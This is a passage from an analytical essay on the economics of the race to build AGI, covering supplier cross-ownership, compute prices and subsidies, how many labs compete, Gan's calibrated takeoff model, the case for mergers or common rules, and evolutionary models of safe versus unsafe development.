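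This example assumes that the same compute can serve customers and help the lab get ahead at the same time. Data centres can switch between the two, but a chip that is serving customers isn't training a new model. Getting the 40 cents might therefore slow the lab's research.

Labs also have to repeat much of the spending. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years. One unnamed Google architect estimated that chips under normal AI workloads last one to two years, and three at most. Competition can make them obsolete sooner. Nvidia's GB200, for example, runs trained models four to five times as fast as its older H100. The estimate of physical lifespan is uncertain, and a shortage could keep old chips in use for longer. But if it's roughly right, a data centre is less of a one-off cost than it would be if chips lasted for decades, and Lee and Wilde's patent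 race, in which firms pay as they go, fits better.

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), customers care about how good a model is compared with its competitors, so one lab's investment lowers the value of another's existing model. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect. Even the leader has to keep investing to hold its position. This gives labs a reason to spend heavily even when the race has no finish line, and it fits the short leads seen since 2023.

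### Suppliers that own part of several rivals

*Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides the AI industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Most models of the AGI race include only the companies in the foundation model layer. But chip makers and cloud companies also finance the labs that buy from them. In a typical deal, the supplier takes shares in a lab, and the lab commits to buying chips or computing power for several years. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls this circular financing, because some of the supplier's investment returns to it as revenue.

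The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* describes how Nvidia invests in OpenAI while OpenAI seeks to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Some suppliers invest in more than one competitor. In November 2025, Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which was already a large shareholder in OpenAI.

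Sales funded by circular financing can still be real. Suppose a supplier invests 10 in a lab, which uses the money to buy chips that cost the supplier 4 to make. The lab has real chips, and the supplier has given up 4 for shares with a nominal value of 10. If the shares become worthless, the supplier has lost 4, or 10 if it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash. The danger is that outsiders may take the sale as evidence of independent demand.

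Shared ownership reduces spending in the basic contest, which assumes independent players. Suppose two labs have some of the same shareholders, so each counts a dollar of its rival's profit as 20 cents of its own. Each then spends 20 instead of 25, because part of what it takes from the rival is a loss to its own shareholders. If each counted the rival's profit in full, they would behave like one company and spend almost nothing.

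A supplier's stake can have the opposite effect, because the supplier profits from the spending itself. Suppose it owns 10 percent of both labs and makes 40 cents of profit on every dollar they spend. If each lab spends one dollar more, the prize stays the same, so the supplier's share of the labs' profits falls by 20 cents, but it earns 80 cents from the extra sales. If the labs agreed to spend less, an ordinary investor with shares in both would gain, but this supplier would lose.

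The size of either effect depends on whether the investor can influence a lab's budget. A small shareholder may have no such influence, in which case the labs can still make independent choices. A supplier has another kind of influence because it decides who gets chips and on what terms. BIS notes that companies typically disclose little about these terms, so outsiders can't easily tell how independent the labs are.

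Supplier financing also links the labs' finances. In the basic contest, a lab gains if its rival goes bankrupt. But if both depend on the same cloud company, the rival's bankruptcy may leave that company with less revenue than it expected and less money to invest. The network analysis in *The AI investment race* shows that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially in more concentrated networks.

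Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, worry that coalitions of suppliers and labs could become entrenched. They think AI capabilities will most likely plateau while customers find it hard to switch, which would keep the existing coalitions dominant even when better alternatives appear. The paper dates from January 2026, and the plateau hasn't arrived, since Epoch AI's capability index kept rising at about its earlier pace through September. Customers could still find it hard to switch without a plateau, but they have more reason to switch while new models are much better than old ones.

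### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Suppliers' prices could also affect how careful labs are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that each buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines each lab's chance of winning the same way effort does in the basic contest. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster imposes a loss on every lab. In the main version, any lab can cause a disaster.

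Two formulas describe what compute produces:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B represent how productive a lab is at each kind of work, and α and β represent how quickly the results grow with compute. The most important term is θ, which represents how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is measured in odds, so a safety of 4 means four-to-one odds, or an 80 percent chance, that the lab won't cause a disaster.

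Jensen and colleagues found that when the labs are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ exceeds α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the cutoff is 1.

For example, suppose two labs each have a safety of 4, which gives a 64 percent chance that neither causes a disaster. Compute then becomes cheaper, and both labs double the amount they use for performance and for safety research. If θ is 2, the extra performance reduces safety more than the extra research raises it, so each lab's safety falls to 2.8 and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 55 percent. If θ is 0.5, each lab's safety rises to 4.8 and the chance rises to 68 percent.

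Real labs would also change how they divide the compute. Including this choice makes the model too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria for a wide range of parameter values. They describe their results as robust observations rather than proofs.

The case for making AI safer by making chips more expensive therefore depends on θ being high, and there is little evidence either way. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They point to one study in which, as language models grew, helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. But chatbots' behaviour in 2022 is weak evidence of how hard it would be to control a system that can do AI research.

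Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found a similar reversal in a later model (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026). In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can either raise or lower the risk.

### Which lab should get the discount?

A government or supplier could also give cheaper compute to only one lab. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible, because the other labs can't compete and the subsidised lab can use its compute for safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the other labs still have a chance of winning and the race continues with more compute.

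The result for large subsidies depends on the assumption that performance is valuable only for winning the race. A lab that can sell a better model, or that wants the benefits of AGI sooner, would keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

If only a moderate subsidy is possible, its effect on safety depends on which lab receives it. Jensen and colleagues modelled two labs, one twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and halved the price of compute for one or both. When θ was moderately high, subsidising the more productive lab was safest, because a bigger lead gave it more room to be careful. When θ was very high, subsidising neither was safest. When θ was low, subsidising the less productive lab could be better, because it would otherwise have neglected safety to keep up.

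Subsidising the more cautious lab isn't always best either. Suppose one lab expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as the other does. In many cases, it's safer to subsidise the less worried lab, because it is more easily tempted to cut corners under pressure and the subsidy reduces that pressure. The more worried lab stays fairly careful without help.

Caution can also mean believing that safety is hard to achieve. In that case, subsidising the cautious lab is better if its rival thinks safety is very easy and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the labs disagree only slightly, the subsidy can backfire.

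Suppliers already charge different labs different prices, and Jensen and colleagues give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. By 2026, several competing labs had rich backers, so no lab had the overwhelming advantage that makes a large subsidy work. Suppliers' deals with labs look more like moderate subsidies to several of them, and suppliers presumably choose the labs for commercial reasons.

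### Limits that money can't quickly remove

According to BIS, the AI boom has been running into growing shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. These shortages limit how much compute labs can get, however much they would spend in the equilibrium of a spending contest.

Suppose two labs in the basic contest each want to buy 25 units of compute at a price of 1, but only 30 units exist. If each gets 15 at that price, each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected gain rises from 25 to 35. The shortage has the same effect as an unbreakable agreement to spend less.

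But suppliers have no reason to keep the old price. If they raise it to 1.67, each lab will want 15 units and will spend 25, as much as it would have without the shortage. The labs' saving then goes to the suppliers. A shortage can therefore slow a race without reducing what labs spend, and a rise in capital spending may partly reflect higher prices rather than more computing power.

Labs also have a reason to book scarce capacity before their rivals do. If one lab buys 20 of the 30 units at the old price, its chance of winning rises to two thirds and its expected gain to 46.7, while the other lab's expected gain falls to 23.3. BIS warns that shortages may worsen over-investment for this reason, as firms secure future capacity with long contracts that they must pay for even if demand disappoints. This is a form of preemption, and a lab can do it before knowing whether it will need the compute.

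Scarce compute can also make it harder for one lab to take the whole market. The leader may have the best model but not enough chips to serve everyone who wants it, so some customers must use a rival's. Zhang and Zhang account for this limit by assuming that any number of customers can use the same trained model, but only as fast as the lab's hardware allows. They also show that learning from users' feedback can eventually produce a single winner. A leader without spare capacity would collect less of that feedback.

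Money may become a limit too. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's article cites an estimate that large cloud companies' cash flow and high-grade bonds could probably cover all of the roughly $700 billion that data centres need in 2026. By 2030, the annual need would exceed $1.4 trillion, more than existing financial markets could provide. Labs that rely on outside investors would probably reach this limit before Google or Meta, which can fund part of their AI spending from their other businesses.

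## The number of labs: two models from 2026

If investors' money became scarce, some labs with no other business to support them would probably drop out, but it isn't clear that this would make the race safer. In the basic contest, fewer labs spend less in total, but each of them spends more. Two models from 2026 add the possibility of a shared disaster, which in both models generally becomes more likely as the number of labs grows. The models make different assumptions about where a new lab's resources come from, which affects what they imply about entry and mergers.

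### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that its AGI causes an existential disaster, or "doom". If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

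There is also a critical number of firms above which each firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

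A simplified race, which is not the one in their paper, shows how a critical number can arise. There are n labs. Each puts a share d of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and if it builds AGI, the chance of a disaster is also d. The first lab to reach AGI gets V if nothing goes wrong, while a disaster costs every lab D. As in the patent races, speed buys a hazard rate of success, and labs discount the future at an interest rate r. When AGI arrives, each lab's expected payoff is

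W = (1 − d)V/n − dD.

In equilibrium, no lab can gain by moving a little money between speed and safety, which requires that

(1 − 1/n)(1 − d)V + aW = d(V + D).

The left side is the lab's benefit from going slightly faster. Its first term is the benefit of the lab winning instead of a rival. D is missing from this term because the lab would suffer the disaster whoever caused it. The second term is the benefit of AGI arriving sooner, which is negative if W is negative. The factor a equals r/(r + H), where H is the labs' combined hazard rate, so it is close to 1 when AGI is far away and close to 0 when AGI will arrive soon anyway. The right side is the lab's loss from making its own AI more dangerous.

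If V is 100 and D is 50, the condition gives these results:

| Labs | Risk of disaster, very scarce resources | Risk of disaster, very plentiful resources | Each lab's expected payoff when AGI arrives, plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 25 |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 8 | 33% | 37% | −10.5 |

The critical number of labs here is four. With eight labs, every lab would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a lab that quit alone would expect to lose about 18 instead of 10.5, because the other seven would carry on. When resources are plentiful, dividing them among eight labs instead of two moves about 12 percent of the total from safety to speed.

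In this example, the critical number is 2 + V/D, so it falls as the disaster gets worse. If each lab lost ten times the value of the prize in a disaster, three labs would be too many.

### Why richer firms can be safer or more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The same is true in the simplified race. When all the labs have more resources, each has less influence over when AGI arrives, because it will arrive soon whatever that lab does.

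If there are few labs, each wants AGI to arrive. Losing influence over the date gives it less reason to hurry, so it puts a larger share of its resources into safety. If there are many labs, each would like to delay AGI. Losing influence then gives it less reason to hold back, so it puts a larger share into speed. At the critical number of labs, they don't care when AGI arrives, and extra resources don't change the risk.

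This result depends on the assumption that risk is determined by how a lab splits its resources between safety and speed, not by its total spending on safety. The same assumption holds in the borderline case of the model by Jensen and colleagues, where doubling both kinds of compute leaves safety unchanged. If increasing both budgets by the same proportion improved safety, richer labs could be safer regardless of how many labs there were.

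According to UChicago Harris, the policy implication is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Supporting the labs without limiting their number could make things worse.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, in races with negative value, even a much larger disaster wouldn't slow anyone down. In its model, the disaster appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy AGI. In the simplified race above, it cancels out of only one term. Doubling D from 50 to 100 lowers the risk with two rich labs from 25 to 20 percent, because each lab still wants its own AI to be safe. The disaster would have no effect only if a lab believed that its own precautions made no difference.

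### A model in which two labs are the worst case

Polborn, one of the three researchers, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that a single developer is safest, two competitors are the most reckless, and adding more makes them less reckless.

In this model, each player decides how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a disaster for everyone. The risk depends only on the highest level of freedom any player chooses. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all of them choose the same level. The highest possible equilibrium level depends only on the player that values winning most.

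Let π be the prize for that player divided by its loss from a disaster, and let α measure how decisive an advantage in power is. The players can stop at a given level only if

α(n − 1)π / (n(n + π))

is no more than the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when one player goes 1 percent further. The left side is the temptation to go further. With many players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins.

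For example, suppose that the chance of a disaster equals the highest level anyone chooses, π is one half and α is 1. In the safest equilibrium, the risk is 9 percent with two labs, 7 percent with five and 4 percent with ten. But two labs are the riskiest number only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a disaster. If π is 3, going from two labs to three raises the risk from 23 to 25 percent, although the risk falls again with larger numbers of labs.

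The models differ in what they assume causes the danger. If the risk depends on the boldest lab, as Polborn assumes, more competitors can reduce it by giving each lab less reason to push ahead, whereas if every lab adds its own danger, more competitors are likely to increase it. The first assumption would fit a single escaped system that destroyed everything, provided all the labs are testing the same threshold, and the second would fit unrelated accidents at different labs.

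Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. Firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience, so too few enter. A first-mover advantage can instead make them deploy too early, which is more likely when their technologies are similar. Frontier labs show little sign of waiting, since they usually release competing models within weeks of one another.

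### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. The race covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Five percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

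Suppose one lab could finish a month earlier than planned. It would gain 0.25 percent from receiving its payoff sooner. Its chance of winning would also rise by 1.67 percentage points from one third, which adds 2.5 percent to its expected payoff because the prize is worth three times what each lab would have anyway. The lab gains 2.75 percent in total but bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it will give up the month only if waiting reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by 8.25 percent, three times the lab's gain.

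With N labs, an interest rate of r, a prize that makes up a share π of the labs' total value, and a parameter κ for how strongly a head start affects the odds, the general condition is

hazard removed by a month of delay ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan splits the 8.25 percent into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together and one of them wins the prize whatever the pace. Only discounting is left, so the labs accept any month of delay that removes at least 0.25 percent.

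| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. Without that progress in safety, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down in Gan's calibration.

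Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months the labs have about 2,900 times as much as they started with. Even a research share of 0.06 percent is then over three times the compute they used for research at the beginning. The 69-month result therefore depends on almost six years of rapid growth in data centres, despite the shortages of electricity, chips and money that labs already face. If compute grew more slowly, the takeoff would take much longer at the same research share.

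### How much of the race comes from the contest

According to Gan, removing the reward for arriving early would close 91 percent of the gap between the 75 percent risk of racing and the 6 percent risk of a common rule. But this figure depends on which cause of racing Gan removes first. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the required reduction in hazard falls from 8.25 to 2.75 percent a month, and the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the reward for arriving early then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the reward closes 65 percent of the gap.

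The order matters because the two causes' effects multiply. The contest's direct reward for a month is 2.5 percent, and the hazard externality triples it to 7.5 percent. The claim that the contest drives the race is therefore fair only if part of the effect is attributed to the externality.

The size of the contest also depends on an assumption. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on research and calculates that at this share a month of delay removes about 8.3 percent of hazard. Discounting and the externality account for 0.75 percent, so Gan sets κ so that the contest accounts for the rest. If labs spent that much because they thought the danger was small, or because their founders wanted to build AGI regardless of profit, Gan would still be attributing their speed to the commercial prize.

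The other main numbers come from a worked example published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example has three companies, an 18-month takeoff, and a probability of catastrophe of 75 percent at full speed or 40 percent if the government limits each company's risk. Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set how much safety research helps. These numbers are the group's judgments about a scenario, not measurements. The drop from 75 to 6 percent under a common rule therefore depends on that scenario, Gan's formulas and the assumed research share all being correct.

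### When the calibration changes or fails

The case for slowing down depends less on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed than the explanation of why labs race does. If that probability is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8 percent, though this removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the 21-point gap if Gan removes it first but only 44 percent on average, so the hazard externality becomes the bigger cause.

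The calibration fails if the risk is below about 11.8 percent, because waiting then removes so little danger that discounting and the externality would push labs past the assumed 50 percent research share even without a contest. Many people's estimates are below that threshold. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5 and 10 percent, although these don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should probably be lower than the model's.

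The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A month of delay reduces danger by giving safety research more time, but it also adds a month of exposure to existing AI. At a 50 percent research share, the reduction is 10.8 percent and the added danger is 2.6 percent in an 18-month takeoff. In a nine-month takeoff, the reduction is 11.0 percent and the added danger rises to 6.4 percent, because the same total danger is spread over half as many months. Delay therefore removes less danger overall, and beyond a research share of 16 percent its value falls as labs go faster. A lab whose rivals spent 50 percent on research would then do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible.

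Gan reports median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this stage from the same forecasting group, so the calibration fails for part of the range that the group considers likely. Labs in the model still race in a nine-month takeoff if Gan keeps κ at its original value instead of refitting it. They spend the maximum of 95 percent on research, finish in seven months and face a 77 percent risk.

Gan leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the takeoff. This income could lead a real lab to go slower, because compute used for research can't also serve customers, or faster, if customers leave whenever a rival releases something better.

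### Adding a lab that brings its own compute

With the prize, technology and κ held fixed, Gan finds that each additional lab makes the others less willing to wait:

| Labs | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

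When a lab joins the race, every other lab has one more rival to take the prize from, and each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. Adding a third lab matters much more than adding a fourth, partly because labs can't spend more than 95 percent on research.

In Gan's model, unlike the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a fourth lab doesn't have to take compute from the first three. It brings as much as each of them has, so the industry's total compute rises by a third. Gan nevertheless assumes in this table that four labs at a given research share are together no more dangerous than three. This isolates the effect of competition on behaviour, but it's unrealistic, because an additional company might also lose control of its AI.

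Gan also tries the alternative, in which every lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The required reduction in hazard is then about 7.5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so each lab in a race of five would be about as willing to wait as each lab in a race of two. Total risk still rises as labs are added in all of Gan's examples with up to five labs, because more of them are doing dangerous research.

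### One lab's restraint

Suppose that one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set. Its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the improvement a common rule would achieve.

Most of this comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals didn't react at all, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. Their reaction adds only four points. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the benefit of a rule for all three. If one lab cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

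Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, UChicago Harris reports, competitors respond to a believable promise of slower and safer development by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on how many labs there are. With two labs, the other always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have anyway, and with four, more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. Having fewer labs could therefore make voluntary restraint more effective, as well as making each lab hurry less to begin with.

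### When every lab publishes its findings

In Gan's model, one way to reach the pace of a common rule without anyone setting a limit is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then advance together, and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would raise the danger for the whole industry in the same proportion as it brought forward everyone's arrival. A lab would therefore weigh all the danger against all the benefit from discounting, as in the calculation behind a common rule, and research would fall to the same 0.06 percent.

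The model supports openness as a way to slow the field, which is surprising because people usually expect open research to speed it up. Publishing gives each lab more findings to build on but removes the commercial reason to produce them. The result holds only if every lab takes part and publishes everything immediately. Gan points out that any delay gives the publisher a head start, that labs can keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read the findings too.

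Current open-weight models are a long way from this ideal. A lab that publishes a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal how it trained the model, and the strongest labs keep their weights closed. If only the followers publish, the leaders can use the followers' findings and still keep their own advantage. Openness also lets people outside the race use dangerous capabilities, a risk that Gan's model doesn't include.

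### Entry, exit and merger in practice

Real changes in the number of labs fall between the two models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so the new lab at first took skilled people from an existing one. It later added resources to the race by raising its own money. Elon Musk's founding of xAI in 2023 brought new money and data centres, which is closer to entry as Gan models it.

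When a lab exits, its resources may also either stay in the industry or leave it. Most of Inflection AI's staff went to Microsoft, so their skills stayed. If SpaceX stopped training frontier models and rented its data centres to competitors, as Zvi suggested it should, its compute would stay too, leaving the industry with one fewer lab and the same pool of resources, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. If SpaceX used the data centres for something else, Gan's model would fit better.

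A merger of two labs usually keeps the pool intact. Google combined its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, but they already had the same owner and weren't competing for separate profits. SpaceX's merger with xAI didn't reduce the number of frontier labs either. Since 2023, no two of the leading independent labs have merged, so there is no good example of how such a merger affects the pace of research.

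Whether a new lab divides existing resources or adds to them also depends on the time scale. When chips and electricity are scarce, their supply is nearly fixed within a single year, so a new lab can get them only by outbidding someone else. Over several years, its money can pay for new factories and power plants.

Counting the labs is another problem, since both models are simplest when competitors are equal. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that a few companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, whereas the project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, had one dominant American company. The new scenario has two rivals a month behind the leader. At Gan's value of κ, this would give the leader a 35 percent chance of winning, so the three would be nearly equal. The average Chinese lag is seven months. A fourth lab that far behind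 three equal leaders would have a 16 percent chance, so it would add some competition, but less than a fourth equal lab would.

GPT-4 led alone for almost a year. More labs now compete at the frontier and progress is faster, which fits the models' prediction. But investment and AI's usefulness in research also grew enormously, and either could have sped up progress without more labs.

### Whether fewer labs would be better

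Both 2026 models support consolidation on safety grounds. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent, slightly more than near-total restraint by one lab would. A single lab would have no rival to beat and would bear all of the industry's loss from a disaster, so it would choose the pace that a common rule would set. It would also have nobody to deceive, whereas a lab under a common rule can still gain by secretly going faster.

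That last point is the best argument for a merger over an agreement, but Gan's model leaves out almost all of a merger's drawbacks, including its effects on prices and customers' benefits and any loss to the public from a catastrophe. A monopoly could charge more and offer less, and nobody could switch to a competitor if it became careless. *Should there be just one western AGI project* adds that merging the West's projects would concentrate power, give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, and tie the project more closely to the US government. It leaves open how well checks and balances inside one project could replace competition between several, and how concentrated power would become even with several.

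The case for merging every lab into one weakens quickly as estimates of the danger fall. Suppose someone considers permanent domination by one company as bad as a catastrophe. In Gan's 75 percent case, the merger would remove 69 percentage points of risk, so it could be worthwhile even if it made domination much more likely. In the 25 percent case, it would remove 21 points, so a merger that raised the chance of domination by 30 points would do more harm than good.

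Merging only some of the labs has many of the same drawbacks as merging all of them, and fewer benefits. If the American labs merged and a Chinese lab stayed close behind, two competitors would remain. The risk in Gan's model is still 53 percent with two labs, and in Polborn's model two can be the worst number of labs. *Should there be just one western AGI project* also raises the possibility that China would speed up in response. A merged American project would have more money for security, but it might be a more attractive target for theft than several smaller ones.

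A common rule looks better in these models, provided that someone can enforce it. In Gan's calibration, it lowers the risk to 6 percent while three separate companies still compete on price, quality and service. Labs would need permission to cooperate on the pace of research, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan argues that regulators could treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

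Labs might welcome such a rule for selfish reasons. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement fits that explanation, but it is equally consistent with simple worry about the technology.

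Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a competitor can help if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. It would need some chance of winning, or the other labs could ignore it. The government would also have to keep it cautious after it fell behind, when officials would be under pressure to let it catch up.

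## Evolutionary models and experiments with human and AI players

Many people expect a competitor that falls behind to take more risks. The models so far assume that each lab decides how much risk to take by calculating its best response to its rivals. People often do something simpler, such as copying whoever seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory studies the results of such copying. It comes from biology, where successful strategies spread because the organisms that use them leave more offspring.

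### A race in which players copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to model an AI race. Two developers compete to complete W development steps, and each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. SAFE costs c and moves a developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a speed s greater than 1, so a developer that always chooses UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the developers split if they tie. In every round, they also share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one that plays it half the time faces half that risk.

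The average payoffs per round are:

both SAFE: B/(2W) + b/2 − c

both UNSAFE: (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + b/2)

UNSAFE against SAFE: (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1))

SAFE against UNSAFE: b/(s + 1) − c

The prize is multiplied by s for unsafe developers because they finish sooner, so they spread it over fewer rounds. With B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p = 0.6, the formulas give:

| Payoff per round | Race of 100 steps | Race of 1,000,000 steps |
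|---|---|---|
| Both SAFE | 51 | 1.0 |
| Both UNSAFE | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | 61 | 0.97 |
| SAFE against UNSAFE | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers. Each one always plays SAFE, always plays UNSAFE, or plays conditionally, starting with SAFE and then repeating its rival's last move. Now and then a developer with average payoff f compares itself with another whose payoff is g, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

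1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))).

Here β is how strongly success attracts imitation. If β is 0.1, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying another that earns 10 more than it does, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less, so developers sometimes copy a less successful strategy by mistake. They also occasionally try a strategy at random. The model predicts how common each strategy is in the long run.

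### When unsafe development spreads

In the race of 100 steps, the prize is worth far more than the market. Two safe developers earn 51 each, but either could earn 61 by switching to UNSAFE alone. If both switch, they earn 30.8 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and developers end up UNSAFE and worse off whether they calculate their best strategy or copy more successful developers.

The result changes with the risk. If the market income is small enough to ignore, two unsafe developers earn s(1 − p) times as much as two safe ones. They are therefore better off both playing SAFE if

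p > 1 − 1/s.

For SAFE to spread through copying, it has to earn more than UNSAFE against opponents who are equally likely to play either. That is a harder condition to meet, because a safe developer gets none of the prize when it faces an unsafe one. SAFE spreads if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, UNSAFE spreads and earns the developers more. Above 78 percent, SAFE spreads on its own. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where UNSAFE spreads although everyone would earn more if they all played SAFE. Regulation that enforces safety helps the developers only in this zone.

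In the upper part of the zone, where p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent in this example, a developer does best to play SAFE if its rival does, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. UNSAFE still spreads because a developer does so badly when it alone plays SAFE. Developers there might need only a believable assurance that the other will play SAFE, whereas at lower risks they would break an agreement unless someone enforced it.

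The upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent when there are five developers instead of two. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer takes the prize from all the safe ones.

### Why a long race calls for different rules

In the race of a million steps, the prize adds only about 0.01 per round, so developers get most of their income from the market. This makes monitoring much more effective than in the short race. Han and colleagues assume that an unsafe developer may be found out in any round, in which case customers reject its product and it earns nothing that round. In the short race, losing 2.4 from the market hardly matters when the prize is worth 150 a round, so a regulator would do better to limit speed directly. In the long race, if unsafe developers are found out half the time, SAFE spreads even when p is zero.

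Han and colleagues conclude that developers can be too cautious in a long race. With that level of monitoring and no risk of a setback, two unsafe developers would each earn 1.5 per round, compared with 1 each for two safe developers. They therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking in long races when the danger is low.

This recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because social welfare here means the developers' average payoff. The market is worth 4 a round no matter how fast the developers work, so in a long race two unsafe developers earn more only because they avoid the cost of safety. In the model, customers get nothing extra from unsafe developers, and the welfare measure leaves out any harm to the public.

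Without monitoring, the case for encouraging risk also depends on how conditional players' payoffs are calculated. These players can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25 percent, even though developers earn more by playing UNSAFE until the risk reaches 50 percent. But a conditional player that meets an unsafe rival also plays UNSAFE from the second round on, and the payoff formula leaves out the risk of doing so. If it faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50 percent and there would be no excess safety to correct.

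In another version, one developer's disaster also costs its safe rival some or all of its earnings. The thresholds for a short race stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has few earnings left to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, the disaster destroys profitable businesses.

Whether the race between frontier labs is short or long in this sense depends on how much they expect to gain from reaching AGI first compared with what they earn from customers in the meantime. A safety scandal may matter less to a lab whose investors are funding it for the expected gains from AGI than to one that depends on its current customers.

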